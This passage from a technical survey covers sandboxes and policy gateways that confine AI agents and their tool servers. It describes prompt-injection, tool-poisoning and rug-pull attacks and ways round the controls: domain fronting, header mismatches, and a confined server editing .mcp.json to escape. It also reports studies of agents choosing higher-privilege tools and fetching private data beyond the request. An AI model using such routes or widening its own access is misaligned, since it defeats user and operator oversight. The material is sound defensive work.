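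The same post argues that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. A compromised agent can send out whatever it can still read if its network access is unrestricted. If only the network is restricted, the agent may be able to get network access by changing a file that another program runs.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox based on this runtime, but the sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. To confine a server, the user can start it through the runtime's `srt` command, or start all of Claude Code that way with `srt claude`, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. The runtime is still a research preview, and its configuration format may change.

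Its network rules are more precise than AgentBound's in that they can treat two sites at the same address differently. On Linux, a sandboxed process has no direct connection to the network, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks everything by default except the connection to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the hostname of each request. In Claude Code's shell sandbox, it also refuses a hostname that resolves only to local addresses, including that of the cloud metadata service. This prevents one form of the request forgery that Padilla described.

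The proxy normally relies on the hostname that the program supplies and does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could use domain fronting, in which the visible hostname belongs to an allowed site but the encrypted request goes to another site on the same content delivery network. A custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can prevent this, but the user must install its certificate inside the sandbox. Allowing all of `github.com` carries the same risk as allowing all of Google's subdomains, because an attacker can collect data there.

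Claude Code's shell sandbox has a much looser default for files than a container does. A command in the sandbox can write only to the working directory and a few other places, but it can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user lists the paths it should not read. Forgetting an entry can therefore leave a key readable, whereas an AgentBound container starts with no user files, so a forgotten entry makes a task fail.

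Some programs do not work in this kind of sandbox. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the settings that direct traffic to the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. A tool server that uses such a driver would probably fail too. Anthropic's fix for shell commands is to run the program outside the sandbox, which leaves a program with access to valuable data unconfined. Docker commands also fail. They would work if the process had access to Docker's control socket, but that access would in effect give it control of the host.

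The runtime also protects files that a confined server could use to escape later. It blocks writes to a project's `.mcp.json`, where Claude Code looks for MCP servers to start, and to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Otherwise, a confined server could add an entry to `.mcp.json` for a second server, which would start without a sandbox in the next session. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it lists the protected paths at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones afterwards.

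A sandbox's behavior when it can't start is also worth checking. If the runtime's usual settings file is missing, the runtime starts with the network blocked and writes restricted. If the file is invalid, it refuses to start. By default, Claude Code's shell sandbox instead lets commands run without any sandbox if a required component is missing. An administrator can change this with the `failIfUnavailable` setting.

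### WebAssembly components

WebAssembly is a compact program format that first became common in web browsers. A WebAssembly program can't call the operating system directly, so it has to use functions that its runtime provides. WASI is the set of system functions for programs that run outside the browser. WASI's *Security* explains that code starts with no access to the outside world and can do only what the host explicitly grants. This is close to the capability model from the first section.

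Wassette, which Microsoft released in August 2025, applies this to agents. It is a local MCP server that loads WebAssembly components and offers their functions as tools. *Introducing Wassette* (Microsoft, 2025) shows a user asking an agent to summarise a blog post with a newly loaded fetch component. The component has no network access, so the user first has to approve access to `opensource.microsoft.com`, which hosts the post.

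A component's policy lists paths and hosts. In the format given in Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a component that did both jobs of the documentation agent could have this policy, with invented names:

```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Read source code, write the README, fetch manuals"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs://workspace/src/**"
        access: ["read"]
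      - uri: "fs://workspace/README.md"
        access: ["read", "write"]
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "docs.example.org"
```

Each component has its own policy, so a developer can give each tool its own permissions by putting it in a separate component. This avoids the problem that Huang and colleagues faced with tools that share one process.

Wassette does, however, let an agent request new permissions during a session, through tools such as `grant-network-permission`. Injected text could lead the model to request access to an attacker's site. In Microsoft's demonstration, the user sees a dialog and decides. If a host runs tool calls without asking the user, though, injected text could lead the model to widen its own permissions. Anyone who uses automatic approval should exclude these tools from it.

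The largest drawback is compatibility. Microsoft says existing MCP servers have to be rewritten for WebAssembly, and it called porting the biggest barrier to adoption when it launched Wassette. There are examples in JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go, but a developer who maintains a working server has little immediate reason to rewrite it. Microsoft is exploring AI tools to help with this. It also claims that components start quickly, use less memory than containers and run heavy computations at near-native speed, but the FAQ gives no measurements, so they can't be compared with the AgentBound figures.

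### Docker's MCP tools

Docker packages MCP servers as images and runs them through its MCP Gateway. According to Docker, the gateway starts each server in a container with restricted privileges, network access and resource usage. *Codex CLI and Docker MCP Toolkit* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the limits as one processor and 2 GB of memory per container, with no access to the host's files. The resource limits address the problem of a server using up the machine's memory or processor time, which AgentBound's file and network permissions do not.

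An image contains the server's installed package and its dependencies, so the server doesn't need open network access to install them at startup. Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* adds that images can carry proof of where they came from and that nobody has altered them. The gateway Docker describes can verify an image's signature before using the image. Like signed manifests, signature checks on images don't protect against a publisher who turns malicious.

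A server started with a plain `docker run` command can't reach the user's files unless the user mounts them, but it can reach the network. MCPProxy's *Docker isolation*, the documentation of an open-source proxy for MCP servers, makes this point and recommends turning the network off for servers that don't need it. A server that needs only one website still requires a firewall or a filtering proxy to block the rest.

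The MCPProxy documentation also warns that anyone who can inspect a container can read its environment variables, including any API keys in them. Vaughan reports that Docker's gateway supplies secrets at run time without putting them in images or exposing them in environment variables. Claude Code's shell sandbox can give a command a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to approved hosts, so a command that leaks its environment does not reveal it. The feature requires the proxy to decrypt traffic and does not currently cover MCP servers.

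### Virtual machines and shared boundaries

All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a server escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtualisation layer to reach the host. Micro-virtual machines are cut-down versions with few simulated devices, designed to start quickly. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation and rates the setup effort as high, compared with low for Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

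Anthropic varies the isolation by product, according to a summary of its account by Willison (2026), a software developer. Claude.ai uses gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in a separate program so that fewer reach the host's kernel. Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap on the user's machine. Cowork, an agent for office tasks, runs in a full virtual machine. Software in any of these layers can have bugs. For example, GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a version of the sandbox runtime that could leave the network open when the policy listed no allowed domains.

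Docker Sandboxes runs a whole coding agent in a micro-virtual machine, with a copy of Docker inside and a workspace that it synchronises with the host. This protects the rest of the computer, but it does not by itself protect the servers inside from each other. Suppose the servers need the permission sets *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₙ. With a separate sandbox for each, server *i* gets only *P*ᵢ. Inside one shared boundary, any server can potentially use

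*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ.

For the documentation agent, a malicious FileSystem server could then use the network access intended for the Fetch server, and a malicious Fetch server could read the source code. Starting all of Claude Code with `srt claude` has the same effect.

A shared boundary also has to allow the access that the agent itself needs. Claude Code can't work without a connection to its model, so the policy normally has to allow `api.anthropic.com`. The API at that address also accepts file uploads, which can be used to get data out, and Willison mentions that Anthropic at first overlooked this. A sandbox around just the FileSystem server would need no network access.

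Operators can combine the two approaches by putting a virtual machine around the agent and a smaller sandbox around each server. But inside an ordinary unprivileged container, bubblewrap can't start in its normal mode, and the setting that lets it start considerably weakens the inner sandbox. Anthropic advises using that setting only when the outer container already provides enough isolation.

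## Gateways that check each tool call

In AgentBound's tests, the sandbox could not stop the redirected cryptocurrency transfer, because the wrong recipient was in the tool call's arguments. A gateway is a proxy between clients and tool servers, so it receives those arguments before the server does and can block the call.

*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on what agents do, describes a typical arrangement. The client connects to a proxy as if it were the tool server, and the proxy opens its own connection to the real one. Neither side needs new code, because an administrator only has to change an address. Every tool list, call and result passes through the proxy. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a production gateway at a large cloud provider, whose operators wanted one policy for many kinds of tools.

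A gateway protects a server only if the agent has no other way to reach it. In Mandato's design, the real servers accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity with a certificate. The host normally starts local servers, so the gateway has to start them instead, as Docker's does. Tools built into the host bypass the gateway. In the poisoning attack that Li and Gao built around the `add` tool, the host's own tool read the SSH key, and a gateway could not have prevented that. But a gateway could have caught the key when the agent sent it to the attacker's server in the `sidenote` argument.

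A developer can also put the check inside the agent program, where it can cover built-in tools and take the conversation into account. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) do this in *Agentao* with permission modes and confirmation prompts in the host, and they claim no formal guarantee. The open-source proxy project agentgateway (2026) objects that code inside the agent is in an untrusted domain. The objection is strongest for coding agents, which can often edit files on the machine where the check runs.

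### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A gateway can apply a policy at two points. At discovery, it removes forbidden tools from the reply to `tools/list`, so their descriptions never reach the model. At invocation, it checks each `tools/call` message before forwarding it.

Filtering tools at discovery is not enough by itself, because injected text can name a tool that is missing from the list, and a model can guess a name. The list can also be out of date. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that, under the July 2026 protocol, each list has a lifetime during which the client may reuse it, so a model may still have a tool's description an hour after an administrator withdraws the tool. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a hidden tool still needs a check if an agent can call it.

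A gateway that checks tools only when they are called can allow puppet attacks, because the malicious tool's description still reaches the model. Removing the tool from the list keeps that description out of the model's context.

How a gateway filters tools depends on how it presents them to the model. *GatewayBench* (2026), a comparison of seven gateways, distinguishes two designs. A flattened gateway puts the tools of all servers in one list and adds the server's identifier to each tool's name. This prevents the name collision that Li and Gao found in Cursor. A hierarchical gateway gives the model a few tools for finding others, which saves context space. It has to filter the search results too, or the model will find forbidden tools.

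### Instructions compared with a proxy

An operator could tell the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how well this works, using a registry of 507 tools in areas such as payments, analytics and messaging. In each of 200 tasks, an agent with permission for one area received a request that called for a tool from another. Some requests named or implied the forbidden operation, some claimed special authority, and some led up to the operation with a harmless first step. In one, an analytics agent was told that the chief financial officer wanted an urgent refund of $5,000.

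Uppala measured how often the model selected a forbidden tool under three conditions. In the first, the model had all the tools from both areas and no guidance. The second added a system prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the model's tool list.

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
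| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the proxy forwards only calls to permitted tools, whatever the model does. The experiment can reveal a bug in the proxy, but it can't measure the proxy's resistance as it measures a model's. The result also depends on correct labels in the registry and a trustworthy issuer for the tokens that state each agent's role.

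The measure also doesn't cover how an agent uses the tools it has. If a payments agent used its own refund tool to send the $5,000 refund to an attacker, that would not count as a violation in Uppala's experiment.

The rates under prompting should also be treated with some caution, because Uppala's set-up forced the model to call a tool in every task. A second experiment allowed refusals and included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With the permitted tools listed in the prompt, Haiku called no tool in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku's 11.5% may therefore not reflect how it behaves when it can refuse. Two of the three models are also small, and current models may follow instructions better. Still, the operator can't know in advance that a model will always comply. Microsoft also reports a violation rate of 26.67% with safety instructions alone,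 in an internal test with 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts.

On 140 ordinary requests, task success was higher with the proxy than with access to all the tools for Llama (82.1% vs. 73.6%) and Haiku (18.6% vs. 16.4%), but lower for Qwen (48.6% vs. 59.3%). Uppala attributes the differences to the changed choice of tools, since the proxy denied none of the permitted calls the models attempted.

Uppala's claim that the proxy adds less than 2 ms of delay holds for the median. Over 1,000 discovery requests on one machine, the proxy took a median of 1.5 ms, but 5% of requests took more than 2.5 ms and 1% took more than 4.4 ms. A database lookup took most of this time. Network delays and many simultaneous users would increase the delay, and the figures do not cover the second check at invocation.

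### A payment rule worked by hand

A list of permitted tools treats every call to a tool alike. A more precise policy is a function

*d*(*c*, *t*, *x*, *s*) ∈ {allow, ask, deny},

where *c* is the caller, *t* the tool, *x* the arguments and *s* any state that the gateway keeps or looks up. When several rules apply, a cautious gateway uses the strictest result: deny before ask, and ask before allow.

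Suppose a household agent has a tool `send_money` with the arguments `recipient` and `amount`. The user wants it to pay only the landlord and the power company, to ask before any payment above €100, and to spend no more than €500 a day. Let *K* be the set of the two account numbers, *r* the recipient, *a* the amount and *s* the total already paid that day. For this caller and tool, the rule is:

- deny if *a* ≤ 0, if *r* ∉ *K*, or if *s* + *a* > 500;
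- otherwise ask if *a* > 100;
- otherwise allow.

On one day, the gateway might receive these calls in order:

| Proposed payment | Paid so far | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 to the power company | €0 | Allow | Known recipient, small amount |
| €300 to the landlord | €80 | Ask; the user approves | Above €100 |
| €50 to a stranger | €380 | Deny | Recipient not in *K* |
| €90 to the power company | €380 | Allow | The total becomes €470 |
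| €90 to the power company | €470 | Deny | The total would be €560 |

Without a daily total, an attacker could avoid the approval prompt by splitting a large payment into many small ones. The gateway also has to reserve each payment's amount before it forwards the call. Otherwise, two simultaneous payments could both pass because each was checked against a total that didn't include the other.

When the decision is "ask", Mandato's proxy holds the call and shows a person the relevant policy clause next to the proposed action. Millstone and colleagues require an approval to cover every part of the held request that matters to the policy. If the approval covered only the tool's name, an agent could get consent to pay the landlord €300 and then change the recipient.

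Rules like this become harder to maintain when servers use different names or units for the same parameter. One server may take `amount` in euros and another `value` in cents. *AEGIS* (2026) uses a language model to map each tool's parameters to common terms in advance, and a policy engine then checks the converted values. But if a tool has no mapping, AEGIS treats the call as outside the policy's scope and allows it by default.

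The payment rule still permits some harmful calls. An injected instruction could make the agent pay a power bill twice, or put a secret in the reference text of a permitted payment. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that the second problem affects single-call permissions in general, because they can't detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument sent to an authorized destination. Stopping that leak requires knowing where the text came from, which data labels can record.

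### Progent's policy language

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed a policy language for such checks and tested it on agents under attack. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look up values in lists, match text patterns, and combine these with "and", "or" and "not". In simplified notation, most of the payment rule looks like this:

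```text
forbid send_money
  when { 100 < amount and recipient in [LANDLORD, POWER] }
  fallback: request user inspection

allow send_money
  when { 0 < amount and amount <= 100
         and recipient in [LANDLORD, POWER] }
```

For each call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with the forbid rules, and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call. A payment of €300 to the landlord matches the forbid rule, so the user decides. The €80 power bill matches only the allow rule and goes through unchanged. The payment to a stranger matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it.

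When Progent blocks a call, a fallback determines whether it stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message to the model. By default, it returns an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's task so that the agent can continue another way. The example omits the daily limit because conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call. To enforce that limit, another component would have to change the policy after each payment.

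Policies can change during a run. A language model drafts the initial rules from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. It first decides, without reading a tool call's result, whether the call could justify an update. If so, it reads the result, which may contain injected text, and writes a new policy.

Ordinary code then compares the two policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. An update from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

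*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and otherwise it is an expansion. Progent decides which it is with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If the update raises the limit from €100 to €150, a payment of €120 is such a call, so the update is an expansion. Lowering the limit to €50 is a narrowing. Replacing the power company with a water company is also an expansion, even though the list of recipients gets no longer.

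Progent automatically applies policy updates that narrow the set of permitted tool calls, and it sends updates that expand the set for approval. The set can therefore only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if injected text completely controls the model that writes the updates. Monotonic confinement doesn't ensure that the first policy was right or that whoever approves an expansion will judge well.

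### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They varied how Progent handles expansions:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Progent accepts every expansion | 1.0% |
| Progent refuses every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the policy and each expansion | 0% |

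The researchers present the headline rate of 1.0% as a worst case with a careless user. In that setting, Progent applies every update regardless of the solver's result, so the low rate shows that GPT-4o usually wrote good policies, and the formal guarantee contributed nothing to it. The 0% rate depends on the assumption that a reviewer with strong security awareness rejects any attempt to add a malicious recipient.

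Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. On ASB, a second benchmark of attacks on agents, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped those as well. Attacks written to manipulate the policy updates raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo only slightly.

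The researchers excluded two AgentDojo goals in which the attacker only steers the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. These goals account for 40 cases in the 629-case version of the benchmark. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel data could mislead a person just as easily. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of tool-call rules, but the score then omits some attacks that use only permitted calls.

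Benign utility fell only slightly, from 79.4% without Progent to 76.3% with it, according to figures that Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) quote in *NOMOS* from the second version of the Progent paper. Shi and colleagues give no figures for delay. Checking a rule should take very little time, but each tool call also leads to one or two extra calls to a language model for updates, and these probably take far longer.

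Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, as both agent and policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and benign utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 successful attacks, 12 involved requests to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. A policy drafted from such a request can't restrict the recipient, so it allowed the attacker's account number. Yu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, and there are only 16 banking tasks, but their explanation identifies a real weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the related objection that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and a malicious tool result may cause an update that relaxes them.

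Progent can run as a library inside the agent or as a proxy. The proxy needs no changes to the agent but does not check calls to the agent's built-in tools. In tests with three agent frameworks and products, about 1% of attacks succeeded in both modes.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's policy engines

Microsoft and Amazon both offer software that checks tool calls against rules. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open source, and Amazon offers Policy as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its cloud service for running agents.

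| | Microsoft's toolkit | Amazon's Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Public preview, April 2026 | Generally available since March 2026 |
| Where it runs | In the agent program or in a proxy | In Amazon's gateway |
| Rules | YAML, Rego or Cedar | Cedar |
| Basic results | Allow, deny or require approval | Allow or deny |
| Content checks | Scans tool definitions and responses | Optional Bedrock Guardrails since June 2026 |

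Rego and Cedar are languages for writing access rules, while YAML is a general format for configuration files. A sample YAML policy from Microsoft denies by default, allows tools on one list, blocks those on another and limits web requests to 100 a minute. Operators also choose how to settle conflicts between rules. For example, a low-priority rule might forbid payments by all agents, while a high-priority rule allows them for the accounts agent. That agent's payment is blocked if any denial wins, but goes through if the higher-priority or more specific rule wins. Reviewers therefore need to know this setting as well as the rules.

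Cedar settles conflicts in one way. A request needs a matching permit rule, and any matching forbid rule overrides it. With simplified names, the part of the payment rule that allows small payments is:

```text
permit (principal == Agent::"household",
        action == Action::"send_money",
        resource)
when {
  ["LANDLORD", "POWER"].contains(context.input.recipient) &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
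  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Amazon's gateway evaluates every request against these rules outside the agent's code. Rules can also use the caller's verified identity. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) describes using identity to limit each user to their own records in an agent's stored memory. For checks that need live information, Amazon offers interceptors, which are pieces of code that run on requests at the gateway (HKU SPACE AI Hub, *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). An interceptor could check a daily spending total, for example.

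Microsoft and Amazon both combine fixed rules with checks that try to recognise bad content. Microsoft's toolkit scans tool definitions before the model reads them. In Microsoft's example, a tool called `read_flie` with an instruction to send files to a stranger gets a risk score of 85 out of 100. The rules for tool names are deterministic, but Microsoft (2026) lists a classifier of the agent's intent as its control against goal hijacking. Amazon's guardrails look for prompt injection and sensitive data in inputs and outputs (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Such detectors can help, but they can miss attacks. Shi and colleagues tested three other prompt-injection detectors on AgentDojo and found them ineffective, with many false positives and false negatives.

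The toolkit can also work inside agentgateway's proxy, where it can remove personal data from a tool's result before the agent receives it. In Microsoft's own tests, each policy evaluation took less than a millisecond for typical rules. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit does not yet detect when individually permitted calls do harm in combination. The toolkit could therefore approve a read of a private repository and then a public post, the combination behind the GitHub case that the NSA described.

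### Checking the rules themselves

Amazon lets administrators describe a policy in ordinary language and converts it to Cedar. This saves work, but a converted rule can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Yu and colleagues found such an error when they used a language model to turn the written policy of a simulated customer service desk into rules. The policy required the user to be authenticated before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start.

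The NOMOS system checks each candidate rule with ordinary code before using it. The code tests whether a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it, whether it refers to arguments that the tool has, and whether its conditions can ever hold. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline's policy and 13% of the 53 for a retailer's. Only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained in the end, and these structural defects explain just part of the reduction. A larger model made some of the same mistakes.

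A rule can pass every structural check and still block legitimate work. NOMOS therefore replays the rules over records of successful runs by an unprotected agent. During development, the replay exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in runs that completed the task correctly. The replay needs no language model, but it can't test situations missing from the records.

On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). The 66.3% would be 36.8% if one confirmation could cover several actions. In the retail setting, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Task success improved or held steady, so the gate was not simply blocking every call.

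The results on AgentDojo's banking tasks allow a direct comparison with Progent, using the same model for both:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

NOMOS permits payments only to recipients that the user named or that appear in the account's history. This stops payments to the attacker's account even if the user's request was vague. It also blocks payment of a legitimate bill if the account number appears only in the bill. In 8 of the 288 attack runs, the agent diverted an injected payment to someone already in the history. The policy allowed these payments, and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks.

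Cedar has its own analysis tool, which can find conflicting rules, rules that have no effect and policies that deny everything. Millstone and colleagues point out that the analysis needs an accurate description of the data the rules refer to. No such analysis can show whether the organisation wanted a limit of €100 or €1,000.

### Policies held outside the agent

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda Data, a data infrastructure company, describe an agent that has to summarise the issues of one engineering project but has a credential that can read many projects. They put the access policy in a proxy that the agent can't change.

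The proxy combines two policies. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and a second policy can narrow it for a particular agent. If *S* is what the owner permits, *P* is what the agent's policy permits and *C* is what the credential gives access to, the agent gets at most *S* ∩ *P* ∩ *C*. Someone who builds an agent can restrict it further but can't restore access that the owner withheld. The proxy must also identify the agent reliably, because an agent that could avoid its own policy would get the maximum access the owner permits.

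A gateway can also modify the calls it permits and their responses. For the project summary, it can add the project's name to the query, limit the number of records, and remove confidential fields from the response before the model reads it. A gateway that could only allow or deny calls would have to block a useful record if one field contained a password.

Millstone and colleagues tested a proxy that checks each tool call, using four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for managing work requests. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context or answer, or if a forbidden action took effect. In 3,621 trials, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% with prompts alone to 0.2% with the proxy. Giving related groups of tasks equal weight reduces the difference to about 41 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval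 from 28 to 55.

The share of trials in which the agent fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 points, because unprotected agents often exposed data while doing the work. This second measure relies on language models as judges and favours a defence designed to prevent exposure.

Removing a value did not always keep it secret. In four answers, the agent reconstructed a protected value that had never entered its context, and in another trial it extracted information from the number of records left after filtering. The evaluation used ordinary HTTP instead of MCP and did not cover limits on running totals, such as the €500 a day in the payment example.

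### Pinning tool definitions

Rules about names and arguments depend on a tool staying the same after someone approves it, but in a rug pull the tool changes. Pinning detects changes to the tool's definition, which consists of the name, description, parameter schema and annotations that the server sends to the client.

When a tool is approved, the gateway puts its definition in a standard form and stores a cryptographic hash of it with the server's identity. Changing even one character produces a different hash. Each time the server sends its tool list, the gateway recomputes the hashes. If one differs from the stored hash, the gateway withholds that tool until someone approves the new version. In the WhatsApp demonstration, pinning would have kept the replaced description away from the model.

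*ToolContractGate* (2026) checks each call against an approved, versioned contract for the tool. The contract states the tool's side effects and whether calling it requires confirmation, so the gateway does not have to trust the annotations that the server supplies. Checking only the server's identity would not be enough, because the same server can later change a tool's definition. The published test version returns decisions without running the tools.

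If tool definitions change as often as the registry entries that Kraishan compared, pinning them will require someone to approve many routine edits, and people who see many harmless changes may stop reading them. A gateway can show only the differences, or it can accept changes signed by a trusted publisher, though the second option has the same weakness as a signed manifest.

A hash also covers only the definition the server sends, so pinning would not have caught the malicious maps server, whose description was truthful. For a local server, an operator can pin the package or container image as well. But the operator of a remote server can change the code behind an unchanged definition without the gateway detecting it. And if the description was already poisoned when it was first pinned, the gateway will keep accepting it.

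### What the routing headers reveal

The headers required since July 2026 carry a call's method and the tool's name. A call to the payment tool looks like this, without the request line, protocol version and client metadata:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_money
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"send_money",
  "arguments":{"recipient":"LANDLORD","amount":300}}}
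```

An ordinary web proxy can block `send_money` by reading the `Mcp-Name` header, but it can't apply the €100 limit because the recipient and amount are in the message body. A gateway that enforces the payment rule still has to decrypt the connection and read the whole message.

A server can mark parameters for copying into additional headers, such as `Mcp-Param-Recipient`. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers permits this for text, whole numbers and yes-or-no values, but not for decimal numbers such as 99.50. An amount in whole cents would qualify. The server's developer chooses which parameters to mark, so the headers may not include the ones a gateway needs. The maintainers advise against marking passwords or personal data, because other machines along the route may log the headers.

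If a gateway reads only the header and the server reads the body, a malicious client could get a forbidden call past the gateway by putting `search` in the header and `send_money` in the body. The specification requires the server to reject such a mismatch, but a server built for an older version may not. Gateways that rely on the header should therefore check the protocol version and refuse requests that use an older one.

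The client sets both the header and the message body, so a match between them doesn't prove that the user has permission. If a header names a customer account, the server must still verify that the authenticated user may access it. Local servers receive no HTTP headers, so a gateway in front of one has to read the tool's name from the message.

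## Permissions derived from the user's task

The payment rule in the previous section applies whatever the user asks for. If an agent handles *n* tasks, and task *i* needs the set of accesses *N*ᵢ, a standing policy has to allow at least

*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₙ.

An agent with a single standing policy can send money even while it summarises an email, because some other task will require a payment. Alternatively, a program can build a separate policy for each task from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. This policy lapses when the task ends. Progent's initial policies are one example. An operator can keep the standing policy as an upper limit, like the data owner's policy in Millstone and colleagues' proxy, so that a badly drafted task policy can't grant rights beyond it.

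### Why models do not limit themselves

A broad policy would matter less if models used only the access they needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete it. For example, an agent could answer a question about the calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or one that opens the user's whole workspace. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A case counted as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool while a suitable low-privilege one was still available.

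Six of the eleven models chose a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made this choice much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 cases, after one low-privilege tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35. A temporary outage can therefore lead an agent to use broader access even when no attacker is involved.

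Ordinary safety training did little to stop agents from choosing tools with more privileges than the task needed. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Another model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer low privileges helped, though less once tools began to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues trained models on worked examples and then rewarded them for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. The training tasks followed the same design as the test tasks, so the gain on real tools may be smaller.

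*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied unnecessary access to private data. A user who asks a banking agent to "check my balance" needs one tool call, but an agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details. Across 720 requests, the seven models tested made 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tool calls as necessary. Precise requests led to almost no extra calls, while vague ones led to about 2.7 times the minimum. The benchmark is strict, since it counts everything beyond the literal request as excess, but people who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted and only 12% wanted.

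The most effective remedy was to give the models a list of exactly the tools the request required. This reduced the average ratio from about 1.7 to 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the necessary tools. When the list contained extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. Asking the models to restate the user's intent first did not help. Having them ask for clarification reduced the ratio to 1.09, but the share of necessary tools called fell to 74%, partly because the benchmark recorded no call when a model asked a question.

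Zhang and colleagues also had models justify each planned call and then remove the unjustified ones. On moderately specific and vague requests, this cut the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68. Most of the improvement came from the removal step, while justification alone raised the ratio to 2.42. A task-derived policy is meant to supply the exact list that worked best and enforce it even if the model doesn't follow it.

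### One request written as a policy

Suppose a bookkeeper selects a supplier in the company's accounts and tells an agent to "pay the invoice from this supplier". The agent also has tools that send email, edit supplier records and delete files. A policy for this request could allow only three tools:

| Order | Tool | Limits on the arguments | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_supplier` | The supplier that the bookkeeper selected | Any number |
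| 2 | `read_invoice` | An unpaid invoice listed under that supplier | Any number |
| 3 | `send_money` | Recipient: the account in the supplier's record. Amount: the total on the invoice from step 2 | One |

The policy specifies where the account number and the amount must come from rather than the values themselves, which nobody has looked up yet. Code fills them in during the task.

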